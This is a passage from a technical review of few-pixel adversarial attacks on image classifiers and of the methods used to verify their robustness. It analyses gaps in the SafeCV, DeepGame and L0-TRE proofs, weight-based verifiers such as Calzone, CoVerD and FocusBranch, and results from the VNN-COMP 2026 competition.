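A guide based on the network can also fail. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) rank the pixels with a substitute network, then change them one at a time and check each change by querying the target. They report state-of-the-art success rates with changes that people can't easily see. However, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that when attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network could change only ten pixels, GreedyPixel failed on 36.8% of images, compared with 0.1% for Sparse-RS. The paper notes that GreedyPixel never revises its initial ranking, whereas SafeCV adjusts its keypoint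 weights.

By 2026, few-pixel attacks easily fooled ordinary networks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested BruSLeAttack, a black-box method that Vo and colleagues published in 2024. By changing ten pixels, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 99.07% of images, using about 98 queries per success. With 100 pixels, it fooled an ImageNet network on every test image, using about 425 queries each.

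The same paper proposes a defence that multiplies the network's raw scores by a new random number at each query. This leaves the top class unchanged but makes the confidences unreliable, and it cut BruSLeAttack's success rate to 54% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on ImageNet. An attacker can partly undo the defence by repeating queries and averaging the results. For a different attack on a CIFAR-10 network, averaging 50 queries at a time raised the success rate from 43% to 70%. The defence should have no effect on SafeCV's search, which needs only the final class and so uses less information than the attacks that outperform it.

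Training a network on few-pixel attacks offers more protection. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results under attack from Sparse-RS, which could change 20 pixels and use 10,000 queries per image. Two CIFAR-10 networks trained on few-pixel attacks still classified 35.2% and 61.4% of all test images correctly, compared with 5.8% to 18.2% for networks trained against other kinds of small change.

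The effect of network type is less clear. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have replaced convolutional networks in many systems. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) found that none of the 32 studies it reviewed had measured whether this design protects against one-pixel changes. When allowed to change 50 pixels, Sparse-RS failed on 40.3% of ImageNet images against a transformer trained to resist small changes, compared with 6.5% to 9.5% against three convolutional networks trained for the same purpose. But a gradient-based attack reduced the transformer's figure to 30.5%, so part of its apparent resistance came from the weakness of the black-box search.

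## When a failed search would prove safety, and what later verifiers changed

When SafeCV finds no adversarial example near an image, one may still exist among the images it never tried. Wicker and colleagues set out conditions under which a failed search would prove that none exists. They extend the result from a finite set of images to all the images in between.

### The 2018 argument

The finite set is the τ-grid, which contains every image you can get by changing any of the original's dimensions in whole steps of size τ. If τ is 0.25 and a dimension starts at 0.5, its grid values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Only finitely many grid images lie within distance d of the original, so a search could in principle try them all.

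Theorem 2 applies to a search that has run to completion with a cooperative player II. The search can reach every grid image through some sequence of moves, so once complete, it finds the nearest adversarial example on the grid. If it finds none within distance d, then no grid image within that distance is adversarial.

Theorem 3 extends this result to the images between grid points. It requires that whenever the network misclassifies an image within L1 distance τ/2 of a grid image, it also misclassifies that grid image. Under this condition, if the network classifies every grid image correctly, it also classifies every image within τ/2 of one correctly, so the region is safe.

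Theorem 4 sets an upper limit on τ using a Lipschitz constant ħ, which limits how fast confidence can change, and a minimum confidence gap ℓ, the smallest difference in confidence between any two images of different classes. Two images of different classes must therefore be at least ℓ/ħ apart. Keeping τ/2 within that distance gives τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ. For example, if ℓ is 0.1 and ħ is 2, steps of up to 0.1 are small enough.

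### Two gaps in the proof

The proof has two gaps that Wicker and colleagues do not discuss. The first is that the L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid images do not cover the region. In two dimensions, a grid cell is a square of side τ. Its centre is τ/2 from each corner along both axes, so the L1 distance is τ, twice what the proof allows. In n dimensions the distance is nτ/2. The balls fill only 1/n! of the space, which is half in two dimensions, a sixth in three and less than a millionth in ten. An adversarial example could lie in the uncovered part even if every grid image passed.

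The appendix asserts that the covering follows from the definitions. The main text allows other distances if the balls cover the region, and L∞ balls of radius τ/2 would cover it because they are cubes that fit together without gaps. But the Lipschitz constant would then have to be the one for L∞, which can be up to n times larger than the one for L1.

The second gap concerns ℓ, which Wicker and colleagues define over all possible inputs. Confidence changes continuously along a straight path from an image classified as "red" to one classified as "green", so the difference in confidence between two images on either side of the class change shrinks towards zero as they move closer together. The minimum difference is therefore zero, and no positive τ satisfies the rule. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images. That would usually give a positive number, but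 only because those sets rarely include images right next to a class boundary.

Even if the theorem were sound, the experiments would not have certified any network, because they stopped early and only turned pixels black or white, and so never completed a search of a fine grid. Wicker and colleagues did not claim to have certified a network, and wrote that they had not yet found a safe one.

### How DeepGame repairs the argument

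Wu and colleagues closed both gaps in DeepGame. They enlarged the ball around each grid image so that it reaches the centre of the cell. Its radius is ½d(k,τ), where d(k,τ) = (nτ^k)^(1/k) is the distance between opposite corners of a cell under L_k. This is nτ/2 for L1 and τ√n/2 for L2. The published lemma omits that the covering may also need grid images just outside the region when d is not a whole number of steps.

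They also replaced the global gap ℓ with the confidence margin at each grid image, which a single query reveals. Every grid image must satisfy

d(k,τ) ≤ 2 × margin / (ħ₁ + ħ₂)

where ħ₁ is the Lipschitz constant for the image's class and ħ₂ is the largest constant among the other classes. In other words, the safe radius around each grid image, its margin divided by the sum of the constants, must reach the centre of the cell.

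For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. Its confidence in class A is 0.9 − 0.2x − 0.2y, and the rest goes to class B. The original image is (0, 0), the region has an L1 radius of 1.5, and τ is 0.5. Each input can be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives nine combinations. Only (1, 1) lies outside the region. The smallest margin among the other eight is 0.2, at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Both Lipschitz constants are 0.2, and d(1,τ) is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The condition is 1 ≤ 2 × 0.2/0.4 = 1, which holds, so eight queries prove the whole region safe.

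In this example the original image alone would be enough, since its margin of 0.8 guarantees a radius of 0.8/0.4 = 2. The grid becomes useful when the tester has only a loose constant. If the tester knew only that each constant was at most 0.4, the original image would guarantee a radius of 1, which is too small. Halving τ to 0.25 would satisfy the condition again, but the grid would need 22 images instead of eight.

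The theorem also guarantees that the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the true minimum by at most ½d(k,τ). This bound is of little use under L1 or L2 with at least two dimensions, because the balls around neighbouring grid images overlap. If every grid image passes, all the balls must share one class. The condition can therefore prove a region safe, but it holds only where the class never changes and there is no adversarial example to measure.

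The number of grid images is a more serious obstacle. Allowing three values per pixel on an MNIST digit gives 3^784 images, or about 10^374, so Wu and colleagues instead compute bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. Monte Carlo tree search gives the upper bound, and A* search gives the lower one. For each grid image, A* adds the distance already travelled to the smallest further distance at which the class could change, calculated from the margin and the Lipschitz constants. It then expands the image with the smallest total. Because the estimate of the further distance is never too high, the search cannot miss a nearer adversarial example on the grid.

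For one MNIST image of a 4, the two searches bounded the maximum safe radius between 0.012 and 2.84 in L2. The lower bound is equivalent to changing one pixel by about 3 of its 255 grey levels, and the upper bound to switching eight pixels between black and white. Each A* round took minutes at first and could take hours as the tree grew. When Wu and colleagues let the searches change more of the image in the same number of rounds, the gap between the bounds widened.

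DeepGame's lower bounds also require a valid Lipschitz constant, which SafeCV's attack did not need. Some of the tools Wu and colleagues suggest for estimating it, such as FastLip and CROWN, need the network's weights, so a tester who uses them is no longer doing black-box testing.

Wu and colleagues state that their results do not extend to L0, the distance used in SafeCV's published tests. An image that differs even slightly from a grid image in ten dimensions is at an L0 distance of 10 from it, and finer steps do not reduce that distance.

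### Checking every small set of pixels

L0-TRE, the tool that Ruan and colleagues built for L0, avoids this problem by changing only t pixels at a time. It tries a grid of values on every set of t pixels in turn, so each grid has t dimensions instead of 784. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million sets of three. With four values per pixel, as in the experiments, checking all the pairs takes 4.9 million altered images, and checking all the triples takes 5.1 billion.

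Ruan and colleagues therefore stopped at pairs of pixels for the 2,400 full-size digits they tested. For 5,300 digits reduced to 14 × 14, they went up to triples, of which each image has only 1.2 million. Checking single pixels took less than 0.1 seconds per reduced image and gave an average robustness of 1.97 pixels, close to the final estimate of 2.1. On a difficult image whose first upper bound was 27 pixels, moving from single pixels to pairs cut the reported uncertainty from 26 to 1.

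However, the rule for raising the lower bound is unsound. L0-TRE finds the altered image with the largest fall in confidence in the original class and checks whether the network still classifies it correctly. If so, it declares every change of t pixels safe. With two classes this works, because the image with the lowest confidence in the original class is the first to be misclassified. With three classes it can fail:

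| Image | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | Confidence in C | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A |
| First pair changed | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | A |
| Second pair changed | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | B |

The first pair causes the larger fall, so L0-TRE checks that image, which is still in class A, and misses the adversarial example in the last row. The proof in the appendix assumes that if a smaller fall means a misclassification, a larger one always does too. Fixing this would take little extra computation, because the tool has already run the network on every grid image and could check all their classes.

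Confidence might also dip between the four values tried for each pixel. Ruan and colleagues bound the size of such a dip with a Lipschitz constant, but the check they describe compares only class labels and does not require a confidence margin larger than the dip. Their lower bounds therefore come from very thorough testing and are not proven.

### Proofs from the network's weights

Verifiers that use the network's weights can cover every value a pixel can take, without a grid. They pass ranges of pixel values through the network layer by layer and calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the margin. If that limit is above zero, no image within those ranges changes class. If it is below zero, the images may still be safe because the calculation can underestimate the margin, so the verifier splits the ranges into smaller ones and repeats the calculation.

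Few-pixel changes are hard to check because there are so many sets of pixels. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five. Calzone, which Shapira and colleagues published in 2023, checks larger groups of pixels that together contain every small set. For example, seven well-chosen groups of three contain all 21 pairs of seven pixels. If the network is safe when every pixel in a group can take any value, it is safe for every smaller set inside that group. Calzone splits any group that fails this check, and once a group is down to the permitted number of pixels, it uses an exact solver.

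*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, which uses groups of pixels of different sizes and estimates in advance which collection of groups will be quickest to check. It was 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four-pixel changes and 5.1 times faster for five.

Both tools waste effort by letting every pixel in a group change at once, even when the attacker may change only a few. Suppose the margin starts at 2.0 and the five pixels in a group can reduce it by at most 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Changing all five could reduce the margin to −0.1, so the group fails. If only three may change, the lowest possible margin is 0.5, and the group passes. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025), which calculates tighter bounds, reports that earlier attempts to apply such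 a limit to the whole image at once often failed even for one-pixel changes. CoVerD+top-t-GP, a version of CoVerD, applies the pixel limit within each group.

Deng, He and colleagues (2026) made the splitting more flexible in *FocusBranch*. Their verifier can require that at least some of the changed pixels, say two out of five, come from a chosen group, while the rest may be anywhere in the image. If it can prove such a case safe, the proof covers many sets of pixels at once. If it can't, it shrinks the group or fixes one more of the changed pixels. It first tries a sample of cases to decide where to start.

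They tested 13 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Before verification, they removed images with a known adversarial example that changed no more than the permitted number of pixels. The table gives totals for the remaining cases, where a case is one network paired with one image.

| Pixels changed | Cases | Proved safe by FocusBranch | Proved safe by CoVerD+top-t-GP |
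|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

At five pixels, FocusBranch's successful proofs took 75 seconds on average for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones, on a server with four high-end GPUs. The original CoVerD proved only 100 of the 740 cases within the half-hour limit.

One convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 neurons correctly classified 94 of 100 test images. For five-pixel changes, adversarial examples were already known for 27 of those images, and FocusBranch proved the other 67 safe, which settled every case.

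These proofs need the network's weights and architecture, whereas SafeCV needs only its outputs. They are still limited to small networks. FocusBranch proved eight of nine cases for three-pixel changes on the largest network in the test, which had 34,688 neurons, taking 13 minutes each on average. For colour photographs, Deng and colleagues tested only ten CIFAR-10 images on one network, again with three-pixel changes, and proved four of the five remaining cases.

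### The 2026 verification competition

General-purpose verifiers handle larger networks but usually a different kind of input change. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a network's weights to calculate limits on its outputs and splits the problem where those limits are too loose. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second.

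The benchmark networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGG16, the ImageNet network on which SafeCV found its shark and pinwheel examples. Benchmark designers describe the permitted inputs as boxes, with a separate range for each dimension. This works well for a faint change across the whole image, but a five-pixel change on MNIST would need a separate box for each of the 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels, so few-pixel verification has needed its own tools.

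A correct proof may not exactly match what a computer does, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer rounds numbers. An image very close to a class boundary may therefore change class depending on the software. For 2026, the organisers ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment and stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted range.

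The entrant most similar to SafeCV was SobolBox, a black-box tool that came twelfth after entering fewer than half of the benchmarks. It spreads test inputs evenly over the permitted region and then refines the most promising ones, using only the network's outputs. If all the outputs it finds are within safe limits, it reports the property as proved. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may have missed a more extreme output.
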